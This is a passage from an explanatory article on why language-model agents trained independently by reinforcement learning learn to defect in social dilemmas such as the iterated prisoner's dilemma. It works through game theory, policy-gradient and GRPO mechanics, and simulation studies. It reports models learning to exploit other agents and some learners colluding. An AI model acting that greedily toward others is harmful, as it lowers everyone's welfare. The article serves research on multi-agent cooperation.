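# Why language-model agents trained independently by reinforcement learning turn greedy in social dilemmas

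## Social dilemmas and training by reward

In reinforcement learning, a computer program acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. AI companies use this method to turn large language models, the systems behind chatbots, into agents that carry out tasks. More and more of these agents have to deal with other agents whose aims differ from their own. Some of these interactions are social dilemmas, in which each side gains by being selfish but both lose if both are selfish. Language models tend to start out fairly cooperative in such games. But when Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open-source models on them, with each player learning only from its own reward, the models learned to take as much as they could. No player profited,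 even though every training step pushed each one towards more reward for itself, and in the simplest game the players finished with less than they had earned at the start.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In a zero-sum game such as chess, the payoffs always add up to zero. One player's gain is the other's loss, so two players have nothing to gain by cooperating. Most of economic life isn't zero-sum, because a trade can leave both parties better off and a price war can leave both worse off. Game theorists call a game general-sum when the total payoff depends on what the players do.

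A social dilemma is a general-sum game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse when everyone does so. Piche and colleagues give an example from 2025, when programs collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting websites that some of the sites went down. Each operator gained by downloading faster, but none benefited when a site went down.

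The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell of the table is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting is better either way, and each player can work this out without knowing anything about the other. If both follow this reasoning, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating, and welfare, the sum of all players' rewards, falls from 6 to 2.

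Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Such a combination is stable, but it can still be bad for every player.

### Playing it again and again

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players meet repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. A strategy therefore has to specify a move for every possible history. A few simple strategies come up throughout the literature.

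*Always-defect* defects in every round. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It became famous in the early 1980s, when it won an IPD tournament for programs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had invited game theorists to submit. It won again against 63 entrants in a second tournament, whose participants all knew the results of the first. Its reputation has slipped since. No strategy is best against every possible field of opponents, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, last revised October 2025), tit-for-tat came only fourteenth out of fifty in the anniversary rerun most like the original.

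Tit-for-tat also performs badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and the two take turns defecting until another accident breaks the pattern. If players make errors at any constant rate below one half, their average payoff in a long game approaches 2.25 per round, which is what they would get by choosing each move with a coin toss.

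*Generous tit-for-tat* repairs this by forgiving some defections at random. How many? There is a formula for the most forgiving rate that still gives stingier players no advantage over plain tit-for-tat. With the payoffs above it comes to the smaller of 1 − (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) and (3 − 1)/(5 − 1), which is one third. (The encyclopedia prints 25%, but that doesn't follow from the formula it gives.)

*Pavlov*, or win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after a payoff of 1 or 0. Two Pavlov players recover quickly from an accidental defection, because both defect in the next round, receive 1, and return to cooperating. Pavlov is weak against always-defect, since it cooperates every other round and receives 0 each time.

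When does it pay to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player? That depends on how much the future counts. Let $\gamma$, the discount factor, be the weight of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. It makes no mathematical difference if $\gamma$ is instead the probability that another round follows. At any moment tit-for-tat is about to cooperate or about to defect, depending on one past move, so a best reply needs only one fixed move for each of those two situations. In an endless game that leaves three courses of play to compare:

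- Cooperating every round earns $3 + 3\gamma + 3\gamma^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{1-\gamma}$.
- Defecting every round earns 5 once and then 1 for ever, or $5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$.
- Alternating between defection and cooperation earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or $\frac{5}{1-\gamma^2}$.

Against tit-for-tat, cooperation does at least as well as constant defection when $3 \ge 5(1-\gamma) + \gamma$, which means $\gamma \ge 1/2$. It does at least as well as alternating when $3(1+\gamma) \ge 5$, which means $\gamma \ge 2/3$. Alternating is harder to deter because the player accepts its punishment at once and then earns another 5. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the value Piche and colleagues used for the IPD, cooperating is worth 30, alternating about 26.3 and constant defection 14. A player who values later rounds that much should therefore cooperate.

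So two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium whenever $\gamma$ is at least 2/3. But two always-defect players are also in one at any value of $\gamma$, because cooperating with an opponent who always defects lowers a player's payoff by 1 and brings no later benefit.

There are many other equilibria. The folk theorem implies that if the players care enough about the future, nearly any level of cooperation can be an equilibrium. The players follow a set pattern of play and punish any departure from it with permanent defection. For example, they might both cooperate in odd rounds and both defect in even ones, for an average payoff of about 2 per round. Cheating in a cooperative round gains 2 immediately and loses 2 in every later cooperative round, so once $\gamma$ reaches about 0.71, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, even though both would do better by always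 cooperating.

The theorem therefore does not predict where two learners will end up. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the equilibrium selection problem, since there are infinitely many equilibria and some of them are terrible. The outcome depends on how the learners adapt and where they start. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed this in 1992 by simulating populations in which strategies that scored well multiplied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Most of their populations ended irreversibly at or near always-defect. With the same payoffs but an initial mix that contained a strategy very close to tit-for-tat, defectors took over at first, then lost ground as they ran out of strategies to exploit, and generous tit-for-tat replaced them.

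A known last round might seem to explain why the agents turn greedy. Suppose both players know that the game lasts exactly ten rounds. Against tit-for-tat, cooperating throughout earns 30 before discounting, while cooperating nine times and defecting in the last round earns 32, because there is no eleventh round in which the other player can retaliate. Both players can see this, so both will defect in round ten whatever happens earlier. Cooperating in round nine then can't earn cooperation in round ten, so both defect in round nine as well, and so on back to the first round. Always defecting is the only strategy that is a best reply after every possible history.

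The games in the language-model experiments lasted ten rounds, but that is probably not why the models defected. Piche and colleagues report that it made no difference whether they trained on games of fixed or random length, and games of random length have no known last round for the argument to start from. The unravelling also requires each player to be certain that the other will reason this way, and certain that the other is certain. People mostly don't play like that. In long games of fixed length they cooperate about as much as in games of uncertain length, except in the last few rounds. And a training algorithm of the kind used here works from the payoffs of games that the players have actually played, without any backward reasoning.

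### From rewards to changed behaviour

The method behind all the language-model results is the policy gradient. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For a language model the situation is the text so far, and the actions are tokens, the words or pieces of words that it can produce next. A move in a game is a short run of tokens. The oldest policy-gradient algorithm is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. In its modern form it changes the model's weights $\theta$, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in proportion to

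$$A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model gave to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes that action more likely. The advantage $A_t$ is how much better the action turned out than a baseline expectation. Training makes the action more likely in similar situations if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

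Subtracting the expected result as a baseline removes much of the noise from training updates without changing their average direction. No payoff in the prisoner's dilemma is below zero, so an algorithm that used raw payoffs would never make a move less likely after playing it. It would raise the probability of better moves more often or by larger amounts than that of worse ones. The updates would go in the right direction on average, but single updates would be very noisy.

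An earlier standard method, PPO, gets the baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, that is trained to predict the reward. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where they trained a model at the company DeepSeek to solve mathematical problems. GRPO takes less computation because it doesn't need the second network. They had the model answer each question 64 times, used the group's average reward as the baseline, and divided each answer's difference from it by the group's standard deviation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the group is large because a GRPO advantage measures only how an answer compares with the others in its group.

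This scheme doesn't fit a conversation between two players well. The text the model sees in round six includes rounds one to five, so hardly any two situations are alike, and sampling dozens of replies in each would take too much compute. Piche and colleagues therefore compare whole games. They start a group of games from the same random seed, so that the random conditions are the same in each. They then subtract the average result of the other games in the group from each game's result, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a player finishes four such games with totals of 30, 24, 18 and 12. The best game gets 30 minus the average of 24, 18 and 12, which is +12. The others get +4, −4 and −12. Training makes the player's moves in the games with positive numbers more likely and its moves in the games with negative numbers less likely.

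In practice the algorithm makes this comparison separately for each round, counting only rewards from that round onwards and discounting later ones. It judges a move in round four by the rewards from rounds four to ten. If the learner defects in round four and the opponent punishes it in round five, the loss counts against the defection. The learner can therefore discover that retaliation lowers its reward, provided that it meets an opponent who retaliates.

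Two other parts of training could in principle keep a model close to where it started. One is a penalty for drifting from the original model. It measures how much the probabilities the new model gives to tokens differ from those the original gives to the same tokens (the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL), and subtracts a multiple of that difference from what training tries to maximize. With a heavy enough penalty, a model that starts out cooperative would presumably stay so. In *DeepSeekMath* the multiple was 0.04. But the penalty is optional. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines GRPO with a multiple that may be zero, and the version in *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) has no penalty term. Piche and colleagues set the multiple to 0 in the IPD and to 0.001 in their two other games. These numbers aren't strictly comparable because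 reward scales differ between experiments, but in the IPD nothing in the training objective tied the models to their original behaviour.

The other ingredient is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA. The experimenter freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition to its weight matrices. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, which has 16 million entries, a rank-32 adapter needs two matrices of 4,000 by 32, or 256,000 numbers. Piche and colleagues used this rank. Adapters save memory and let the experimenter store many earlier versions of a player in little space. They also limit how much the model can change, but a move in the IPD was just the letter A or B, and an adapter of that size should easily be able to change which one the model is more likely to output.

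Lastly, a learner needs an opponent. In self-play, the current version of the model plays both sides of a batch of games, receives an update, and then plays against its updated self. The alternative is a frozen opponent, whose weights do not change during training. The choice matters because a frozen opponent is a fixed part of the learner's environment, like a maze, while a self-play opponent changes after every update.

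### What "naive" and "independent" mean

Training is *independent* when each player's actions get credit only for that player's own reward. Independent training is also *naive* when each update treats the other players as part of a fixed environment, ignoring that they are learning too. Meulemans and colleagues use "naive" for agents trained this way.

A naive learner can take a whole game into account, including the punishment it will suffer in later rounds. If it trains for long enough against a frozen tit-for-tat player, it may well learn that cooperation earns it more reward, and its assumption that the opponent never changes will be correct. But it ignores how its behaviour affects the opponent's next update. If Alice defects against Bob today, Bob's training may make him more likely to defect tomorrow, and no term in Alice's update accounts for that. Opponent-shaping methods add this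 effect to the calculation. An agent trained with them can still pursue only its own reward, but it differs from a naive learner because it anticipates how its opponent will learn.

*Greedy* behaviour means taking as much as possible regardless of what the other player does, such as defecting every round or bidding the maximum for every item. The term describes what a player does, whatever its motives. A player that defects only in reply to defection is not greedy, even if it defects for a hundred rounds in a row. (Textbooks on reinforcement learning also use "greedy" in a different sense, for a policy that always picks the action with the highest estimated value.)

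In self-play, the two players share one set of weights, but this doesn't determine whether they learn independently. What training maximizes depends on how it assigns credit, so the model doesn't necessarily learn to maximize the total reward, even though every point won by either side is a point for the same model. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) also treats independent learning and parameter sharing as separate topics.

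The difference is easy to see in the formulas. Write $A^1$ and $A^2$ for the two players' advantages and $g^1$ and $g^2$ for the directions that make their respective moves likelier. Leaving out the time steps, independent training with shared weights changes those weights in proportion to

$$A^1 g^1 + A^2 g^2.$$

If both players were instead learning to maximize welfare, the change would be

$$(A^1 + A^2)(g^1 + g^2) = A^1 g^1 + A^2 g^2 + A^2 g^1 + A^1 g^2.$$

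The last two terms use each player's result to adjust the other player's moves, and independent training lacks them. Suppose Alice defects while Bob cooperates, and she gets 5 and he gets 0. Her above-average result makes her defection more likely, and his below-average result makes his cooperation less likely. No term in the update uses Bob's low result to make Alice's defection less likely. Because both players run on the same weights, both changes apply to the one model that will play both sides in the next game.

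## Theory: why each learner's own gradient points to defection

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a short calculation shows that the model learns to defect unless training includes the two missing terms, in which case it learns to cooperate. Repeated play is harder to analyze because the other player can retaliate, and what the model learns depends on how strongly that player does so.

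### A single round

Suppose the first player cooperates with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. With the payoffs used so far, the first player's expected reward is

$$V_1 = 3pq + 0\cdot p(1-q) + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q) = 1 + 4q - p - pq.$$

A naive update depends only on how $V_1$ changes with the player's own $p$ while $q$ stays where it is:

$$\frac{\partial V_1}{\partial p} = -(1+q).$$

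This is negative for every possible $q$, so a small step towards defection always raises the learner's expected payoff. It is −2 against an opponent certain to cooperate and −1 against one certain to defect, which match in size the gains from defecting in the payoff table, 5 − 3 and 1 − 0. Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same two incentives as the chance to exploit and the wish to avoid exploitation. With these payoffs, exploiting a cooperator gains twice as much as avoiding exploitation, so the incentive to defect grows as the opponent becomes more likely to cooperate.

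The second player's derivative is $-(1+p)$ by symmetry, so both probabilities fall until they reach zero. This agrees with a general result from *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in Iterated General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2000). When two players with two actions each follow their own gradients, their strategies, if they converge, converge to a Nash equilibrium. The only Nash equilibrium of the single-round prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

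Policy-gradient training estimates this slope from sampled rounds. Suppose two players each cooperate 80% of the time, earning 2.76 per round on average. Each player averages 2.4 in rounds where it cooperates and 4.2 in rounds where it defects. The advantages are therefore −0.36 for cooperating and +1.44 for defecting, so training shifts probability toward defection. If only one player drops to 70% cooperation, its average reward rises to 2.94 and the other's falls to 2.44. But training pushes both players toward defection, and once both are at 70%, each earns 2.61, less than at the start. The slope there is still negative, at −1.7, so training keeps lowering both players' cooperation rates.

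The speed of the move toward defection depends on how the weights determine $p$, because training adjusts the weights and changes $p$ only indirectly. If a single weight sets the log-odds of cooperating, the slope with respect to that weight is $-p(1-p)(1+q)$. For two players who cooperate 80% of the time, the slope is −0.29. At 99% it is only −0.02, although the incentive to defect is larger. A player that hardly ever defects rarely finds out what defecting earns. In a group of 64 single-round games, a 99% cooperator has about an even chance of never defecting. A strongly cooperative model could therefore change little for a while before its cooperation starts to decline.

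### One policy playing itself

In self-play $p$ and $q$ are the same number, and each player earns

$$V(p) = 1 + 3p - p^2, \qquad \frac{dV}{dp} = 3 - 2p.$$

This derivative is positive everywhere between 0 and 1. The more a policy cooperates, the more it earns against itself. Yet the naive update for the same policy in the same game is negative everywhere. The two disagree because changing a shared $p$ changes both players' behaviour, and the derivative has a part for each:

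$$3 - 2p = \underbrace{-(1+p)}_{\text{my move, my reward}} + \underbrace{(4-p)}_{\text{your move, my reward}}.$$

| Probability of cooperating | Effect of own move | Effect of the other's move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | +3 | +1 |
| 0.8 | −1.8 | +3.2 | +1.4 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | +3.5 | +2 |
| 0 | −1 | +4 | +3 |

A player learning to maximize the sum of both players' rewards would also follow the total. That sum is $2 + 3p + 3q - 2pq$, and its derivative with respect to $p$ is $3 - 2q$, which equals $3 - 2p$ when the players are identical. In *Best Response Shaping*, Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024) proved that, for symmetric games in general, following the full gradient of a policy's reward against itself is equivalent to self-play with shared rewards. Their algorithm multiplies one player's reward by the gradient for both players' moves. Naive training multiplies the reward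 by the gradient for that player's own moves only, which drops the $4-p$ term.

They also proved that the full gradient is zero in a zero-sum game, because one copy of the policy gains only what the other loses, so their average result never changes. A program learning a zero-sum game such as chess by self-play therefore has to use only the own-move part of the gradient, which credits each player with its own result. In a social dilemma, using only that part leaves out the only part of the gradient that favours cooperation.

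Sharing one set of weights does not bring that part back if each action gets credit only from its own agent's reward. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) showed in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games* that, for any number of agents running on one network, the average update is then the one that improves a single randomly chosen agent while all the others keep the current policy. In the prisoner's dilemma, that update is $-(1+p)$.

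They also proved that this kind of self-play reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium in finitely many steps under two conditions. Each step must bring at least some minimum gain, and the game must have some measure of skill that goes up whenever a player finds a profitable change from playing like its opponent. The single-round prisoner's dilemma meets the second condition, with defecting as the skill.

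Piche and colleagues also tried training language models with the missing part restored, by giving each player the summed reward.

### When the other player reacts

The calculation for a single round doesn't determine the best strategy in the iterated game, because a player who defects now may receive lower rewards in later rounds. The simplest way to include later rounds is to let each player react to the other's last move. Such a *reactive* strategy consists of two probabilities, one for cooperating after the other player has cooperated and one for cooperating after it has defected. The second is the player's forgiveness, $f$, and the first minus the second is its reciprocity, $r$. Tit-for-tat has $r = 1$, while always-defect and always-cooperate both have $r = 0$.

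Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, worked out the gradient for an endless game between two such players. They used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost $c$ to give the other player a larger benefit $b$. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the fractions of rounds in which the two players cooperate in the long run. The first player then earns $b x_2 - c x_1$ per round. The second cooperates at its forgiveness rate, plus an extra $r_2$ for each round in which the first cooperated, so $x_2 = f_2 + r_2 x_1$. Putting this into the first player's payoff gives

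$$b f_2 + (b r_2 - c)\,x_1.$$

The first player controls only $x_1$. Cooperating a little more lowers its payoff by $c$ and raises it by $b r_2$, where $r_2$ is the opponent's degree of reciprocity. The gradient therefore raises both of the player's probabilities of cooperating if $r_2$ is above $c/b$ and lowers both if it is below. The player's own strategy affects the size of the gradient but not its sign.

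Suppose $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, so that the threshold is 0.5, and compare two opponents:

| Opponent | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | $r$ | Payoff from always cooperating | Payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 95% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Reciprocal | 90% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The unconditionally kind opponent cooperates more than the reciprocal one in both situations, but a selfish learner who meets it doubles its payoff by learning to defect. A learner who turns against the reciprocal opponent loses half its payoff. A high rate of cooperation before training therefore doesn't protect against defection by itself, because it doesn't show how the player would respond to a defection.

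The 3/0/5/1 game has no fixed cost of cooperating, but the same reasoning works if the single-round derivatives take the place of $c$ and $b$. A little more cooperation costs the first player $1 + x_2$ and brings back $r_2(4 - x_1)$. So cooperation pays when

$$r_2 > \frac{1 + x_2}{4 - x_1}.$$

The threshold is 1/4 when both players nearly always defect and 2/3 when both nearly always cooperate. Keeping cooperation going takes more reciprocity than starting it, because a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. This is also why generous tit-for-tat forgives only one defection in three, because forgiving more would lower its reciprocity below 2/3 and reward defection.

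If both players learn at the same speed from the same starting strategy, they stay identical, as two copies of one model do, so each faces an opponent as reciprocal as itself. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that if their reciprocity is below $c/b$ and the learning steps are small enough, it stays below. Both players become less willing to cooperate in either situation and never become more willing again. With summed rewards there would be no such threshold, because each player earns $(b-c)x$, which increases with any extra cooperation.

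The starting point therefore matters a great deal. In *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations* (McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin, 2021), two players who both start by cooperating unconditionally learn to defect, while two who both start with tit-for-tat go on cooperating. Before any learning, the two pairs behave identically, cooperating in every round of the first game.

Most starting points lead to defection. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs whose strategies could depend on both players' last moves. Each learner repeatedly tried a small random change to its strategy and kept it if its own payoff rose. The benefit was again twice the cost. From 100,000 random starts, about 6% of pairs ended in mutual cooperation and the overwhelming majority in mutual defection. Pairs that began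 at always-defect never left it, however large the benefit was relative to the cost. This follows from the formula, because an opponent who always defects has $r = 0$, so any small step towards cooperation brings the cost $c$ and no benefit. Replacing one learner in the pair with one whose objective also included total payoff and equality led most pairs to cooperate.

### Large populations

When many learners play one another, the outcome can depend on how much their learning rates vary. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 learners with random reactive strategies, again with $b = 1$ and $c = 0.5$. At every step, each learner played all the others and then moved along the gradient of its own average payoff. When all the learners had a learning rate of 0.2, the population ended at always-defect. When the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average, the population ended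 close to generous tit-for-tat, with nearly the highest total payoff possible, even though each learner still followed only its own payoff gradient.

In both populations, strategies start out random, so the average degree of reciprocity is zero. The gradient therefore lowers every learner's probability of cooperating at first, both after cooperation and after defection. The fast learners soon defect almost all the time. A slow learner surrounded by defectors hardly ever sees a cooperative move, so its reply to cooperation has almost no effect on its payoff, and the gradient barely changes that reply. Against a population of pure defectors, forgiveness (the probability of cooperating after a defection) falls 999 times as fast as the probability of returning cooperation. A slow learner that started out willing to return cooperation is still willing to when its forgiveness runs out, so it ends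 up close to a tit-for-tat player.

At this stage nobody forgives, and the populations differ only in how willing their members are to return cooperation. The population that was about to fail had the higher average willingness, but it lacked strong reciprocators. The gradient from a meeting between two players contains the factor $1/(1 - r_1 r_2)^2$, which is about 28 when both have a degree of reciprocity of 0.9 and less than 2 when both are at 0.5. Two strong reciprocators keep cooperation going for a long time once it starts, so a few of them can outweigh many weaker ones.

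Switching the learning rates after this point did not change the outcome. The equal-rate population still ended at always-defect when given varied rates, and the varied population still reached generous tit-for-tat when given equal and sufficiently low rates. In the successful population, the strongest reciprocators became more forgiving first, and the rest followed. By step 5,800 all of them almost always returned cooperation, and they forgave about 41% of defections on average. Their forgiveness rate then drifted slowly towards 50%, where the degree of reciprocity is exactly $c/b$.

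That end point is fragile because a degree of reciprocity of exactly $c/b$ gives the other player the same payoff whatever it does, so no player has a reason either to change or to stay. In a population with equal learning rates, raising everyone's forgiveness by one millionth caused a collapse into defection. A population with varied rates was also destabilized by such a change, but recovered. In 500 trials with random disturbances, the varied populations always regained full reciprocity and the equal-rate populations never did.

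The result has limits, since some benefits were too small to sustain cooperation however much the learning rates varied. Chance often decided the outcome in populations of ten, whereas in populations of a thousand the outcome was nearly certain, whether or not cooperation survived. Slow learners also can't create reciprocity, only preserve what was there at the start.

Learners who all have the same learning rate can also reach cooperation if they keep changing partners. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin showed this with the 3/0/5/1 payoffs, games of about 10,000 rounds on average and strategies that depended on both players' last moves. When they put 1,000 learners in permanent pairs, the average payoff fell close to 1, the payoff for mutual defection. When each learner got a new random partner after every update, the average first fell and then rose to 3, the payoff for full cooperation. Here too,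 most learners turned to defection first, and the few who still returned cooperation and punished defection then made it profitable for the others to cooperate.

New partners also helped in a prisoner's dilemma where the best joint plan is to take turns defecting. Large populations found that plan, while most fixed pairs defected. In a game where two players prefer different options but would both rather match than choose differently, the fixed pairs did well and the large population struggled. If all 1,000 agents had started at always-defect, changing partners would not have helped, because no agent would have reciprocated.

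The results on fixed pairs are more relevant to the language-model experiments than the results on populations. A model in self-play plays against itself, so it doesn't encounter slow learners or a stream of new opponents with different strategies.

### Random fluctuations

So far, nearly all the learners have followed exact gradients or compared exact payoffs. Real training estimates these from a limited number of games, and the errors can change the direction a learner takes. They might help a learner stuck in defection find a better strategy by chance.

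Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, found that random fluctuations in learning can help cooperation a lot. Their two learners used temporal-difference learning, the family that includes Q-learning, rather than policy gradients. Each learner kept a running estimate of how much reward would follow from each move after each possible outcome of the last round. It usually chose the move with the higher estimate and occasionally chose at random. When the estimates came from exact averages, at most 40–50% of random starts led to Pavlov (win-stay, lose-shift), the only stable strategy in their model that kept cooperation going despite mistakes. When the estimates came from batches of a few thousand rounds, the share rose above 80%, and it came close to 100% at some settings.

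Their suggested explanation is that Pavlov withstands random disturbances better than its rivals. Always-defect was stable at every setting in the exact calculation, but chance kept knocking pairs out of it, while pairs that had reached Pavlov tended to stay. The learners also had to value the future highly and explore neither too much nor too little. (*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, also from 2023, describes a route from always-defect to Pavlov for Q-learners that start with suitably optimistic estimates.)

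Wolfe and Plotkin found that adding small random errors to every update of gradient learners helped cooperation in a population but not in isolated pairs. The population, whose learners had equal learning rates, reached something like generous tit-for-tat. Of 1,000 noisy pairs, 98.9% had fallen below 5% cooperation by step 1,240, and the other 1.1% stayed near full cooperation.

The two experiments differ in both the learning rule and the available strategies, so they don't show which difference explains why noise helped one kind of pair and not the other. Reactive strategies can't include Pavlov, because Pavlov depends on a player's own last move as well as the other player's. A language model doesn't fully match either experiment, because it can play Pavlov but learns by gradient. It also chooses its words by softmax, which gives every option a probability that rises smoothly with its score,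 and Barfuss and Meylahn left open whether their result holds for softmax learners.

### What is different about language models

The learners in these models remember only one round. A language model sees the whole game so far, so it can respond to a defection by defecting for eight rounds, or forgive only the first defection, and no single number can describe its degree of reciprocity. The logic behind the threshold still applies: cooperating lowers a player's reward now, but raises its total reward if it makes the other player cooperate enough more later. But a longer memory needn't make good outcomes easier to reach. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) points out that when players have many possible policies, constant mutual defection often has a larger basin of attraction than policies that maintain cooperation, meaning that more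 of the possible starting points lead to it.

The games are also much shorter, and later rewards are discounted. In an endless game without discounting, each act of cooperation brings its full return. Discounting reduces that return, so the condition for cooperation becomes $\gamma b r > c$. With $b = 1$, $c = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the required degree of reciprocity $r$ rises from 0.5 to about 0.56.

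The third difference is that a language model uses the same weights to reply to cooperation and to defection. A reactive learner has a separate parameter for each reply, so the gradient can change one without changing the other. That is how the slow learners remained willing to return cooperation even as they stopped forgiving defection. In a language model, an update that makes defection more likely after a defection may also make it more likely after cooperation, even if no game in the batch tested that reply. If so, a language model could lose its reciprocity faster than the theory predicts. Habits learned in other training could instead keep the two replies separate, and only experiments can show which effect is larger.

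Because the players share weights, self-play also resembles the least promising case in the theory, where all learners are identical and change in step. Piche and colleagues depart from this a little by having the current model play some games against earlier versions of itself, kept in a buffer, so that it doesn't do well only against its latest habits. Whether this would preserve cooperation, as slow learners did, depends on how the earlier versions behaved. Playing against versions that reciprocated would reward cooperation, but playing against versions that cooperated unconditionally would give the current model more chances to practise exploiting them.

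The last difference is in the noise. Wolfe and Plotkin added errors of the same typical size whatever the learner's current strategy. In language-model training, the errors come mostly from variation in the sampled moves, which shrinks as the model becomes more certain. If the model defects in every round of every game in a group, all the games have the same result, every advantage is zero, and the update contains nothing that could lead back to cooperation. So the noise that got other learners out of always-defect fades as a language model approaches that strategy.

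## Experiments with small learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

Since the 1990s, researchers have simulated these learning processes with players much simpler than a language model, usually short tables of numbers or small neural networks. These players start with random or arbitrary settings, so they have no habits of cooperation for training to preserve or destroy. When both players learn by naive policy gradient, they usually end in mutual defection, as the theory predicts. Players that learn by other methods have sometimes cooperated, which helps show what the prediction depends on.

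### Q-learners in the 1990s

Sandholm and Crites (1996), in *Multiagent reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied players that used Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of the total discounted reward it will collect if it makes move $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as it can afterwards. After each round it adjusts the estimate for the move it has just made:

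$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $r$ is the reward from that round, $s'$ is the new situation and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. To explore, the learner sometimes makes the move with the lower estimate.

Some players kept their estimates in a lookup table. A table that covered only the last round needed eight numbers, one for each of the two moves after each of that round's four possible outcomes. Other players used a recurrent neural network, which feeds some of its output back in as input and can in principle retain information from any earlier round.

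Barto's *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Adaptive Neural Networks* (1996), the final report on the grant that supported the research, describes the design. The payoffs were 0.3, 0, 0.5 and 0.1, and the discount factor was usually 0.95. Each pairing had 100 games of 300,000 rounds, and the last 100 rounds of each game counted as the result. Players moved almost at random at first and explored less as the game went on. According to the formula used, exploration ended after about 6,200 rounds, or 2% of the game.

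Against a fixed tit-for-tat player, all the learners found the best reply, lookup tables after thousands of rounds and networks after tens of thousands. In a further test, the researchers varied the discount factor of a lookup-table player in steps of 0.05. At values up to 0.2 it always defected, from 0.25 to 0.65 it alternated between defection and cooperation, and from 0.7 upwards it always cooperated. In theory the best reply to tit-for-tat changes at 1/4 and at 2/3, so the learner found the best reply at every setting, in all 100 games. This naive learner pursued only its own reward, and it cooperated because its opponent's strategy made cooperation more rewarding.

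Two Q-learners playing each other had more trouble cooperating. Barto writes that "clear cooperation seldom emerged", but the players did not simply converge to always defecting. Pairs with lookup tables earned much more in total than pairs that included a network. Some of the lookup-table pairs settled into lopsided cycles, in which both players cooperated in one round and only one of them cooperated in the next. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3, and when only one player cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 5. The exploited player in such a cycle therefore averages 1.5 per round, and the other averages 4. The cycles may have lasted because 1.5 is still better than the 1 that each player gets from mutual defection. Pairs of networks cooperated less, and the two players in each pair always earned equal payoffs.

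Barto suggests that networks need more examples than tables and may therefore need to explore for longer. In tests, players cooperated more when their exploration declined ten times as slowly, which fits this idea. With no exploration, the outcome depended on the starting estimates, and pairs often cooperated, partly because none of the payoffs was negative. If a player's estimates all started at the same value of zero or less, the first move to earn a reward got the higher estimate, and the player never tried the other move. An opponent that explored could take advantage of such a player.

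Pairs cooperated clearly more when both players remembered one round than when both remembered two or three. One possible reason is that the number of situations to learn about rises from 4 with one round of memory to 64 with three, so the learner gets less practice in each. However, a player with a longer memory than its opponent earned slightly more.

### Policy gradients and LOLA

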